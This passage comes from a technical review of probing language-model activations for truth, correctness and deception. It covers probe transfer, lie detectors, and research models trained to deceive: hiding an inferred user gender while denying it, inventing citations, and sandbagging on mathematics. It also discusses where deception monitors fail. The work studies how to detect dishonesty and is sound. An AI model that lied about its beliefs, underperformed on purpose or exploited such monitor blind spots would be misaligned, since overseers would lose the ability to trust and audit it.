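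### A better measure of similarity

The spectrum study also explains why cosines between probes can mislead. Activations vary a lot along some axes and hardly at all along most others. A probe's weights on the quiet axes barely affect its scores, but they count fully in the cosine. The study therefore compares probes w₁ and w₂ by their Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data. Since wᵀΣw is the variance of a probe's scores, the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data. Leaving out Σ gives the ordinary cosine.

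Suppose the activations have a variance of 1 on the first axis and 0.01 on the second. Probes with weights (1, 2) and (1, −2) give similar scores, because nearly all the variation in both comes from the first axis. Their Mahalanobis similarity is (1 − 0.04)/(1 + 0.04) = 0.92, while their ordinary cosine, which ignores the variances, is −0.6.

In Llama-3.3-70B, the data effectively varied along fewer than 200 of 8,192 dimensions. Ordinary cosines were near zero for most pairs of domains, including some with almost perfect transfer. The Mahalanobis similarity accounted for 98% of the variance in transfer scores, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

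This fit is less surprising than it looks, because if a domain's own probe separates its statements almost perfectly, any other probe whose scores correlate strongly with that probe's must separate them too. The measure also requires activations from the test domain and a probe trained there, so it is more useful for explaining transfer than for predicting it. Still, the fit shows that a low ordinary cosine is weak evidence of separate truth directions.

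*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the paper's directions for science questions and for high-school biology questions had a cosine below 0.16. Choosing biology answers with the science direction was still 20 percentage points more accurate than choosing them by the model's probabilities, compared with a gain of 24 points on the science questions. The paper interprets low cosines as a sign of separate subspaces, but noise may also have lowered this one, because the biology direction came from very few examples.

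### Why failed transfer does not rule out a shared direction

A probe uses whatever separates its training classes best, and a shared signal may not be the strongest one available. Suppose activations have three components:

| | Shared component | Geography component | Fiction component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about geography | Truth shifts it by ±1 | Truth shifts it by ±3 | Unrelated to truth |
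| Statements about fiction | Truth shifts it by ±1 | Unrelated to truth | Truth shifts it by ±3 |

Components that shift with truth have noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, while components unrelated to truth vary with a standard deviation of 4.

The difference of means and LDA both give (1, 3, 0) for geography and (1, 0, 3) for fiction. Each probe is almost perfect on its own domain, but the cosine between them is only 0.1. The geography probe is 53% accurate on fiction because unrelated variation in the second component outweighs the shared signal. The Mahalanobis similarity on fiction is also low, at 0.08. Yet the shared component alone classifies both domains with 98% accuracy. LDA trained on both domains together gives roughly (1, 0.05, 0.05). It finds the shared component because the other two are unreliable in the combined data.

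Successful joint training does not prove that a shared signal exists either. If the geography signal hardly varied across statements about fiction, and the fiction signal hardly varied across statements about geography, one probe could add the two unrelated signals and work on both domains. Azizian and colleagues found a hint of this when a probe trained on all seven of their tasks performed about as well as one made by adding the weights of the seven separate probes.

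The better test uses a kind of task left out of the training data. Liu and colleagues found moderate accuracy on this test, while Azizian and colleagues found large drops in accuracy. Liu and colleagues trained on 14 tasks and Azizian and colleagues on six, which may explain part of the difference.

### Removing truth directions in stages

The spectrum study used iterative nullspace projection to look for general and specific truth directions. It first removed directions that worked across all domains, then those that worked for groups of domains, and finally those for single domains. The first general direction was at least 85% accurate in every domain. After the shared directions were removed, a direction fitted to a single domain was still accurate in that domain but near chance in the others.

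A second experiment used LEACE to erase one kind of truth at a time. New probes, each trained on one of the other kinds, still classified that kind perfectly. They transferred to only some of the remaining kinds, and which transfers failed depended on which kind had been erased. The researchers conclude that some directions serve several kinds of truth but not all.

The number of directions found depends partly on the method, because iterative nullspace projection keeps adding directions until it can no longer separate the classes. Some of the domain-specific directions may also track how the language model phrased its false claims. The evidence that some directions are more general than others is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular number of directions.

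To test whether an eight-billion-parameter Llama model uses these directions, the researchers added them at layer 15. They used 1,024 factual questions, each with a correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Most of the domain-specific directions helped. On average, they raised the log odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by 0.05, while the general direction lowered them by 0.07.

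Those changes multiply the odds by about 1.05 and 0.93, so steering rarely changed which answer the model preferred. The test also contained only factual questions, whereas the general direction had to cover sycophancy as well. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. The researchers suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific directions, and that only those specific directions affect the output. Alternatively, probe weights may be poor steering vectors, as Sadeghi and Becker found. In that case, a general direction closer to the difference of means might work better.

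Post-training also changed how the directions relate. Probes transferred better between sycophancy and the other kinds of truth in base models than in the chat models made from them. In the Qwen models, this change appeared only when the researchers penalized large probe weights more heavily. They suggest the change may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but they did not test whether it causes sycophancy.

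### Whether a model's own answer is correct

In most of these experiments, the model reads a statement that someone else wrote. Azizian and colleagues instead tested whether a probe can detect when the model's own answer is wrong, which is a different property. If a model has learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia, its activations can mark "The capital is Sydney" as false, but if it answers "Sydney" because it learned the wrong fact, its activations may not mark that answer as false.

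*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) contrasts refusal with correctness. The model determines whether it refuses, so its activations must encode refusal, but whether an answer is correct also depends on the world. In that study, a probe predicted correctness at most about three percentage points better than the strongest baseline that used only features of the prompt, a difference within the variation between test runs.

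A probe may still detect that a model failed to recall anything relevant. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that internal states mostly reflect whether the model recalled something relevant. Errors that draw on learned associations produce activations much like those of correct answers, so standard detectors miss them. Other errors form separate clusters and are easier to detect.

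The model's output probabilities may reveal the same uncertainty, so a probe should be compared with them. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) found that controlling for output confidence removed 60% of the probes' signal on average across 14 models. How much remained depended on the architecture and training. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measures what activations add to a detector that already uses the output. For multiple-choice questions, adding activations raised AUROC by 0.03 in a Qwen model and 0.06 in a Llama model. For detecting invented identifiers, the increase was less than 0.005, but the detector was already close to perfect.

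Armstrong and colleagues report much larger gains. They computed a difference-of-means direction from right and wrong answers to 50 questions, then chose the candidate answer with the highest projection onto it. The best layers were about 65–70% of the way through the models. Across five models, this method chose the right answer to 45–80% of science questions, compared with 35–48% when choosing by average log probability per token. On TruthfulQA, it chose the right answer to 72–81% of questions, compared with 29–40%.

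They conclude that the models encode more about correctness than their outputs show. But the direction was fitted using 50 labelled questions, while the baseline used none. The baseline also scored each answer separately, although a model might choose better if given all the options together. On TruthfulQA, the direction may reflect how the dataset's correct answers are worded. The advantage disappeared when a model wrote its own answers. Using the direction to choose among five of the model's answers to each trivia question gave 35.3% accuracy, slightly below the 36.0% for its default answer, although a perfect choice would have reached 46.7%.

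A badly measured output can also make activations look more informative than they are. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) examines a software library that measures confidence by the probability of the word "True". The library reads this probability at a point where Qwen3 models nearly always write something else. For the four-billion-parameter model, this confidence measure had an AUROC of 0.42 on exam questions and 0.19 on trivia, both worse than guessing.

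A model's activations can encode correct answers that the model does not give. In three open models, scores based on activations ranked correct answers above wrong ones more often than output probabilities did, with an average relative gap of 40%. In some cases these scores ranked the right answer first every time, yet the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Output confidence therefore accounts for much, but not all, of what probes detect, and the remainder varies with the model and the questions.

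### A probe that transfers to new questions

Wrong answers can differ from right ones in superficial ways, such as length, and a probe that relies on length in one dataset may fail on another. Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to prevent this by changing the labels. They added "True" or "False" after each of the model's answers and trained a probe to predict whether that word correctly described the answer. When the four combinations of a right or wrong answer with "True" or "False" are equally common, neither the answer alone nor the added word alone predicts the label.

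They trained probes on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and tested them on HaluEval, which contains general questions, and PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. The probes worked best around the middle of each model. The table compares a small neural network trained on the new labels with one trained on ordinary right-or-wrong labels at the end of the answer and a linear probe (LDA) trained on the new labels.

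| Model and test set | New labels, neural network | Ordinary labels, neural network | New labels, LDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, HaluEval | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-2-2B, PopQA | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HaluEval | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HaluEval | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, PopQA | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

The new labels improved transfer in five of the six cases, but the two setups also used different tokens, which could explain some of the difference. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that a single linear direction misses part of the correctness signal.

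Their labels make this conclusion doubtful. If wrong answers tend to be longer, a long answer followed by "False" usually counts as agreement, and a long answer followed by "True" as disagreement. Length alone doesn't predict the label, but length and the added word together do, and a neural network can learn that combination. Balancing the labels therefore removes the shortcut for a linear probe but not for a neural network. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their networks may be doing something like this.

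The linear results are safer evidence because a linear probe cannot combine the answer with the added word. It can succeed only if the model has already combined them. In Gemma, LDA reached 0.71 on TriviaQA and 0.70 on HaluEval, which suggests a modest signal that transfers.

Bhandari and colleagues also tested how many dimensions it takes to capture this signal. They retrained the neural network on only the axes along which Gemma's activations varied most. With 64 axes, the network kept 85% of its above-chance performance on TriviaQA but only 56% on PopQA. With 256, it lost nothing on PopQA. A small number of axes may therefore seem adequate on familiar questions but miss much of the signal on obscure ones.

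### Statements that a document does not support

Researchers use the term "contextual hallucination" for a claim that the source text contradicts or does not support. The claim may still be true, as when a summary states a correct fact that is not in the article. To detect a contextual hallucination, a model has to compare the claim with the source text rather than with facts it learned in training.

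In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) detected hallucinations using the activations of an "observer" model, which reads text that another model wrote. The observer reads an article and a summary, and the researchers apply a logistic probe to its activation at the final full stop. GPT-4.1 models wrote the last sentence of each summary, which was either faithful to the article or contained an invented detail. The researchers scored the probes by F1, which penalizes both missed hallucinations and false alarms.

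The probes reached 0.97 and 0.99 on two collections of news articles. In the 42-layer Gemma-2-9B, F1 was 0.98 by layer 17 and stayed above 0.95 until layer 37. A probe trained on either collection worked almost as well on the other, while a measure of word overlap fell from 0.78 to 0.42 in one direction of transfer.

The harder test used 2,000 short stories, some with a last sentence that contradicts an earlier fact, such as a bald man going for a haircut. The probe reached an F1 of 0.75 on Gemma-2-9B in the main comparison and 0.84 on the larger Gemma-2-27B. These scores are less impressive than they look, because a detector that flags every story would score 0.67 if half the stories contain a contradiction. After Gemma-2-9B was trained further on stories without contradictions, a new probe scored 0.89.

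The evidence for the "single direction" in the title is limited. The researchers tested transfer only between the two news collections, so the news and story directions may differ. But on all three datasets, the MLP blocks in layers 7 and 8 raised the score of a layer 10 probe, and the block in layer 9 lowered it.

Steering gives another reason for doubt, because it suggests that the probe's direction may partly track whether text is new or repeated. Adding the direction at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B increased the share of summaries with hallucinations to 86%. Subtracting it reduced the share to 35%, but 84% of the summaries then repeated text, and a model that only repeats itself has fewer chances to invent something. In a large collection of ordinary text, the passages that scored lowest on the direction were also repetitive.

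### What Tarski's theorem rules out

Jansma (2026), in *Truth is not a direction*, argues that no probe can identify truth in general. The argument adapts a theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski, which states that a sufficiently expressive language cannot define truth for all its own sentences. English can describe a language model and its probe, so we can write:

"The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE."

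If the probe labels the sentence true, the sentence is false. If the probe labels it false, what it states is correct, so it is true. The probe is wrong either way. This holds for any probe with two possible outputs, linear or not.

Jansma tried this with a simple probe for the four-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. After training on 120 sentences, the probe was 94% accurate on 36 others, but its scores on sentences like the one above followed no clear pattern. The probe scored "This sentence is written in English" correctly, so self-reference alone did not cause the problem.

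A probe could give degrees of truth between 0 and 1 instead. For "This sentence is not true", the score x would have to equal 1 − x, so x = 1/2. But the problem returns with "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5". A score below 0.5 makes the sentence true, and a score of 0.5 or more makes it false. Ruling out sentences that refer to an exact cutoff avoids the contradiction, but then the language can't express everything about the probe's scores.

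The argument is sound, but it does not refute the experiments on truth directions. Those experiments test only whether a direction separates true from false statements within restricted sets of simple statements that never mention the probe. Jansma accepts that probes work surprisingly well in such cases. The argument also applies to any other truth detector that gives a fixed verdict on every sentence, including a human judge, so it is not specific to directions in activation space.

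Even without self-reference, no computer program can correctly label every statement of arithmetic as true or false, and that includes a language model with a probe attached. In practice, probes fail on much easier material, such as the counting tasks of Poulis and colleagues.

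## Detecting dishonesty from a model's activations

A truth probe cannot tell a lie from an honest mistake, because both are false. To look for honesty, researchers usually keep the statement the same and change the persona the model is told to adopt. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical pair of prompts, "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" and "Pretend you are a deceptive person making statements about the world". The same text follows each prompt, such as "The blue whale is the". Since the statement is identical, any difference between the activations must come from the instruction. Many papers call a direction fitted to that difference an honesty or deception direction.

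### From truthfulness to honesty

This kind of contrast goes back to Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), who proposed in *Representation Engineering* that models be studied through patterns across whole activations instead of single neurons and their connections. They extracted truthfulness and honesty in different ways. Truthfulness applies to a text, so they showed the model a text, asked how truthful it was, and took the activation at the last token of the prompt. Honesty is something a model does as it writes, so they took activations at every token of its response, once after telling it to be honest and once after telling it to be dishonest.

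To find the honesty direction, they took the difference between the two activations in each pair, flipped the sign of every second difference, and computed the first principal component, the axis along which the resulting vectors vary most. They flipped the signs because this computation normally starts by subtracting the average. If every difference is roughly the same vector s, subtracting the average removes s and leaves only noise. After flipping, half of the vectors lie near s and half near −s, so the average is close to zero and the axis of greatest variation runs along s. The result is nearly the same as a difference of means, but a principal component has no sign, so researchers still need labels to tell which end is honest.

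The direction distinguished honest from dishonest instructions on new examples with over 90% accuracy. Zou and colleagues then built a lie detector by adding up the dishonesty scores from the middle 20 layers, where the direction worked best. In one test, the model played a student who had to report a grade of D− after throwing out the teacher's gradebook. At first the model said it would admit to the D−. When the researchers added that the student had to avoid a bad grade, the model claimed a B+, and the detector's score rose.

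The score also rose in the honest answer, at the words "say that I did better", where the model was describing a lie it would not tell. The direction therefore responds to the topic of lying as well as to lying itself, a complication Zou and colleagues acknowledge.

Zou and colleagues have weaker evidence that models are often dishonest. On TruthfulQA, the 70-billion-parameter chat version of LLaMA-2 gave the correct answer the highest probability for only 29.9% of questions, while the best truthfulness directions identified it for 69.8%. They attribute most of this gap to the model knowingly giving answers it represents as false. But a misconception can be the most probable text after a question without the model asserting something it believes is false. When simply asked how truthful each answer was, the model identified the correct one for 59.2% of questions, which closes about three quarters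 of the gap and suggests that it was not hiding much.

### What the pair of prompts mixes together

The two halves of such a dataset differ in several ways. Only one half contains the word "deceptive" and gives the model the role of a deceiver. Under that prompt, the model may also be preparing a false ending to the sentence, and it may represent an intent to mislead. These features always occur together in the training data, so a probe trained on it could be detecting any of them.

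Suppose the deceptive role adds a vector R to the activation and an intent to mislead adds a vector M, perpendicular to R. The difference of means, which the probe uses as its direction, is then R + M. When a model lies unprompted, only M is present, and the probe's score rises by |M|². When a model writes a con artist's lines for a user's novel, only R is present, and the score rises by |R|². If R is three times as long as M, the score rises nine times as much for the fiction as for the lie.

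To remove one confound, Natarajan and colleagues cut the statement short, as Bajwa and Poesio did. They leave out the last five tokens, so the probe usually sees "The blue whale is the" without "largest" or "smallest". But the model didn't write those words, because the researchers supplied them. Nobody is misled either, since whoever wrote the prompt asked for a deceptive person. The "deceptive" examples may therefore contain no deception at all. Different tests are needed to find out what a probe has learned:

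| What the probe may have learned | A case that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| An instruction to deceive | The model lies for an incentive, without being told to |
| A deceitful role | The user asks for fiction about a liar |
| A false statement | The model makes an honest mistake |
| An intent to mislead | The model misleads someone with a true statement |

Natarajan and colleagues found that the standard probe wrongly flagged many harmless pieces of fiction as deceptive. In another example, the prompt told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. An airline executive then asked whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive.

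They suggest that the probe may treat telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. The probe could have learned this from its training data. If the supplied statement is true, the deceptive half pairs a lying role with a true statement, and a longer statement may be recognizably true more than five tokens before it ends.

### Where in the network, and in how many directions

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) looked for deception in longer texts that models wrote themselves. They used six models from the Qwen 2.5 family with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, two of which DeepSeek had trained further for reasoning. Each model wrote arguments for right and wrong answers to exam questions on subjects such as law, marketing and nutrition. Another model checked whether the arguments followed the instructions. The researchers then trained a logistic probe at each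 layer on the last token's activation.

Accuracy was close to 50% in the early layers, peaked about two thirds of the way through the network and then declined slightly. The smallest models stayed below 70% at every layer. The ordinary models with 7 and 14 billion parameters reached about 80%, and the reasoning model with 7 billion parameters exceeded 90%.

Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes did best much earlier, about a third of the way through Llama-3.1-8B. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Those probes could succeed by detecting the instruction in the prompt, but a model may have to work out the right answer before it can recognize an argument for a wrong one.

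The probes could work better on larger models partly because the data is better. A text classifier judged 66.5% of the smallest Qwen model's responses to be deceptive, compared with 79.2% of the largest model's, so the probes had clearer examples from the larger models. Boxo and colleagues also doubt that writing a wrong argument on request is real deception. Their probes may instead detect which side of a question the model is arguing for.

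The researchers counted the directions that carry the signal using iterative nullspace projection, which removes one probe's direction per round. Accuracy fell to chance after 20 rounds in the three-billion-parameter Qwen model and after nearly 100 in the largest Qwen model and the larger DeepSeek model.

These counts do not mean that a model has 100 separate representations of deception. Let δ be the difference between the two class means, and let θ be the angle between δ and the probe's weights. Removing the probe's direction leaves a difference of length

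|δ| · sin θ

If cos θ is 0.2, for example, sin θ is 0.98, so one round removes 2% of the difference. If every new probe is at the same angle to the remaining difference, it takes 113 rounds to reduce the difference to a tenth of its original size. A single shift between honest and deceptive examples can therefore produce a count above 100, even though removing δ itself would erase the linear signal in one round. The count should also be higher when the initial signal is stronger, which may be why it was higher in the larger models.

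When researchers repeatedly train a probe and remove the direction it finds, each new direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones, yet many of them classify the same examples better than chance. It is therefore misleading to speak of "the" honesty direction. Two teams could find perpendicular honesty directions in the same model, using the same data, and both could be right. A monitor that uses only one of these directions misses the information along the others. To show that a model represents several kinds of deception differently, researchers need to compare examples of each kind.

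### One probe on ten kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues made such a comparison with Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers. They wrote 16 pairs of prompts for specific kinds of deception, such as white lies, bluffing, concealment and forged evidence, and 34 more that varied the wording of the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty. They also wrote seven control pairs about behaviours such as joking. In a first experiment, they trained 2,000 probes with different combinations of prompts, facts, tokens and layers, then measured how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explained:

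| Choice | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of prompts | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens used | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The small share for the layer may not hold across the whole model. In Gemma they tried only layers 20, 25 and 31, which lie between about 48% and 74% of the way through. Boxo and colleagues found chance accuracy in early layers, so including some of those would probably have made the layer matter much more. The experiment supports only the claim that, within this range, changing the prompts makes more difference than changing the layer.

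Natarajan and colleagues conclude that their probes detect an intent to deceive, because changing the prompts matters far more than changing the facts. But a probe that detected only the instruction, or the role it assigns, would show the same pattern, since both change with the prompts and not with the facts.

The main test used layer 20 and ten datasets in which Gemma wrote the responses. The table shows the AUROC of the standard "honest person" and "deceptive person" probe on five of these datasets, next to the best result from the 16 specific pairs.

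| Dataset | Standard pair | Best specific pair |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user in a game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Writing disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Doubling down on a lie about a known fact | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberately doing badly on a test | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying about a known fact under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

An AUROC of 0.374 is worse than chance and means that the standard probe tended to rank truthful answers as more deceptive than lies. The Boeing question is of this kind. EleutherAI saw similar reversals in a lie-detection contest, where each of five linear probes ranked examples in the wrong order on at least one unfamiliar dataset.

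The last column is optimistic because it shows the best of 16 probes, picked after the results were known. The best single probe, chosen on a small validation set, averaged only 0.721. When the researchers picked the best probe on half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, against about 6% by chance, so some probes do have a real advantage. Knowing the kind of deception in advance helped less reliably. On artificial data for the 16 kinds, the matching probe beat the standard one for 12 kinds but ranked among the top three for only eight.

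The 16 probes also overlapped in what they detected. Those for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies gave very similar scores, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.97, while the scores from the probe for made-up sources differed from all the others.

Activations can contain the information even when a probe fails to transfer. When Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on part of each dataset and tested it on the rest, its AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Such a probe can use quirks of its dataset, but the gap between these scores and 0.374 is too large for a weak signal alone to explain.

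Detectors other than linear probes can have this problem too. A post on Anthropic's alignment blog describes training whole models to answer whether they had lied. The models were trained on their own lies in half of 12 settings and tested on the other half. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on familiar kinds of lie but was only about 0.70 to 0.75 on new ones.

### Why a lie detector needs verified beliefs

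Suppose researchers train a model to say that the sky is green, and a probe detects no dishonesty when the model says it. The probe may have missed a lie. But training may instead have changed the model's belief, or taught it to produce the word "green" automatically, without representing the claim as false. In either of those cases the probe's result is correct, even though the statement is labeled a lie.

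Wrong labels limit the score that even a perfect detector can get. If only a fraction q of the supposed lies contradict a belief, and all the honest labels are correct, a perfect detector flags only that fraction and none of the honest answers. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two groups, is (1 + q)/2, or 75% when q = 0.5. A high score can also be misleading, since a detector might get it by recognizing reflexes.

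In *Did you lie?*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) reviewed seven families of open models that researchers had trained to behave deceptively. They found little evidence that most of these models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. Many of the models started from Llama-3.3-70B, which is unreliable when describing its own behaviour even without such training. It falsely confessed to behaviours it hadn't been trained to perform, such as inventing citations, on 17.5–20% of questions, compared with at most 2.5% for two newer Qwen models.

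Labels can also be wrong simply because the answer key is wrong. One existing dataset labels a model's wrong answers to questions about dangerous topics as lies if the model answered correctly in a harmless context. When Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key, it disagreed with 34% of the labels on supposed lies.

To prove that a model believes the opposite of what it says, researchers need a way to find out what it believes, which is already a kind of lie detection. They can therefore test detectors only on lies that some method can already expose, and these may be easier to detect than the lies they worry about most.

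### Prompted lies and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues began with lies that a prompt requests. They selected trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then asked them again under one of 64 prompts that encouraged honesty or 64 that encouraged lying, through pressure, role-play or direct instruction. They tested this on 31 open models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and compared four detectors:

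- The **Apollo probe** follows *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025). It learns from the standard honest and deceptive prompts and averages its score over the tokens of a reply.
- The **Did-You-Lie probe** asks the model "Did you lie in the last message?" and reads the activation at its yes-or-no answer. Its training data include liars who confess and liars who deny it, so it has to distinguish an honest "no" from a dishonest one.
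- The **unrelated-questions classifier** asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after a reply and uses the probabilities of the answers.
- The **reasoning judge** is a separate language model that reads the whole conversation, including the reasoning the model wrote before it replied.

The researchers searched for the best layer in each model for the two probes. All four detectors tended to do better on models that scored higher on a general capability index, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71, but the trend had many exceptions. Kimi K2.6 had the highest index score of the 31 models, yet the Did-You-Lie probe reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.73 on it, compared with 0.93 on the much smaller Qwen3.5-27B. One possible reason for the trend is that more capable models are better at following an instruction to lie, which would make the labels more accurate.

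The harder test used 13 models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to hide something. They trained seven kinds from each of two closely related Qwen models with 27 billion parameters, and left out one model that didn't lie consistently. Some invented academic citations, praised themselves or deliberately made mistakes in mathematics. Others assumed that the user was a woman, or a man, and denied doing so. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, one of these reasoned that the user was female and wrote "allée", the feminine form. When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasoned that it knew but replied that it had no such information.

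The researchers kept only examples in which the written reasoning showed the hidden belief. Because they had trained the models on such reasoning, the models might have been repeating it without holding the belief, so the researchers also looked for the belief in new kinds of task. The gender models acted on it in 60% of cases with one Qwen version and 78% with the other. On 94% of new questions, the mathematics models reasoned about underperforming. These results are good evidence that the models held the beliefs, but they don't prove that a belief was active in every denial.

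The researchers tested the detectors by asking the model about the hidden behaviour and about things it was not hiding. A gender model lies when it says that it doesn't know the user's gender but is honest when it says the same about the user's age. The replies look alike, so a detector can learn little from their wording. The table gives median scores on prompted and trained lies.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
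|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the Apollo probe's sharp drop in balanced accuracy comes from its threshold. The researchers set it so that the probe flags 1% of ordinary conversations, but on the trained models this threshold barely separates lies from honest answers. A lie still scores higher than an honest answer 75% of the time. If the scores for lies and for honest answers are normally distributed with equal spread, the best threshold would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.68. That would recover roughly half of the drop, and the rest comes from a loss of signal in the scores.

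The original paper on this probe reported that it caught 96% of lies in a role-playing test while flagging 1% of ordinary replies. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code set the threshold for flagging a reply using individual tokens instead of each reply's average score. When they corrected this, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies.

The two probes seem to fail for different reasons. When the researchers gave an ordinary Qwen model the secret about the user's gender in a prompt, without training the model, the Apollo probe's balanced accuracy was still only 0.50. That probe was trained on statements about topics such as whales, and it may not detect lies that deny knowledge. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85 on the prompted version, so for that probe, training the model makes the lie harder to detect.

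The reasoning judge did best on the trained models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But it had an advantage because the researchers had selected examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief. It would have less evidence if a model didn't write its deception down.

Cooney and colleagues conclude that such detectors may help as one of several tools in an audit, but can't yet support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has a hidden goal" with 95% confidence. The models they trained learned from examples generated by prompting, so lies that arise in other ways during training could be easier or harder to detect.

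### Probes that read several layers

*Telling FIBS* tested whether more flexible probes do better by comparing four designs, all of which read six layers spread between 30% and 90% of a model's depth. Two designs score each layer separately and average the results, one using linear probes and the other small neural networks. The other two combine information across layers and tokens, and the more flexible of these, the axial probe, is a small transformer. When detecting whether AI agents were secretly pursuing a second task, the four designs had AUROCs within 0.05 of one another on most of the larger models. The exception was Kimi K3, where the linear design reached 0.89 and the axial probe 0.98.

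The axial probe also did much better than the earlier detectors on the newer Qwen version of Cooney and colleagues' trained models. Its AUROC was above 0.90 for four of the seven kinds and 0.81 to 0.83 for the two with a secret about gender. A simpler score, based on the probabilities the model gave to admitting or denying a lie, had about the same median, so the improvement is not evidence that the lies can be detected only from the activations. For the mathematics model, the axial probe reached only 0.63. *Telling FIBS* suggests that this model may not believe it has a hidden goal when it denies one, in which case the denial would not be a lie.

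## Role-play, steering and whether answers depend on the direction

Researchers can use a direction to catch lies in practice only if it still represents the same thing outside the short prompts they used to find it. A model may be playing a character, following an order to deceive or answering at the end of a long conversation. To correct a model with a direction, they also need the model's answers to depend on that direction. Recent experiments raise doubts about both conditions.

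### A truth direction that reverses during a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) followed a truth direction through conversations with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They took yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and added "Yes" and "No" to each in turn. A logistic probe then had to tell from the activation at that word whether the answer was right. They summarized its performance on a set of questions by

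margin = Σ [s(right answer) − s(wrong answer)]

where s is the probe's score. A negative margin means that wrong answers score higher.

In the first test, a user announced that it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer. After two examples, the margin on new science questions was negative. The probe might have learned only to detect the answer the model was supposed to give, so for the later experiments the researchers added opposite-day versions of the questions to the training data and still labelled each answer by whether it was true.

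They then replayed two existing conversations as though Gemma had taken part in them. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. General science questions kept a positive margin throughout both, but the margin on questions about the topic of the conversation turned negative. The model's answers followed a similar pattern:

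| Questions | Right answers, no conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

Gemma had not written its side of these conversations, so unfamiliar text could have caused the reversal. To check this, the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, changing the user's messages only where Gemma's replies required it. The readings changed in much the same way.

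The reversal was already present at about layers 24 to 26, where the probe first worked reliably, and in most later layers, so reading a different layer would not have avoided the problem. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed a similar but weaker reversal, and the 4-billion-parameter one showed little change, so larger models may be more prone to it.

The study covers only a few conversations, and the right answer to "Do you experience qualia?" is open to dispute. The chakra conversation is better evidence because its questions have clearer answers.

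### The model, the role or the probe

A reversed reading could mean that the model has changed its mind. It could also mean that the direction tracks what the current speaker believes, or that the probe has stopped measuring anything like belief. Training on opposite day does not settle the matter, because someone who plays that game still knows the truth. For a right answer, the possibilities line up as follows:

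| Situation | Is the answer true? | Does the speaker believe it? | Would the speaker give it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Opposite day | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chakra role, question about chakras | Yes | No | No |

The first two rows describe the probe's training data, where truth and the speaker's belief always match. A probe that detected the speaker's belief would therefore make no errors in training, but its outputs would reverse in the chakra conversation.

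Two further experiments support this explanation. In a scripted argument between two models, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth with the speaker, which would be unlikely if the model's beliefs had really changed. A science-fiction story about a conscious model also had much less effect than the conversation in which the model spoke as one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore interpret the changes as role-play.

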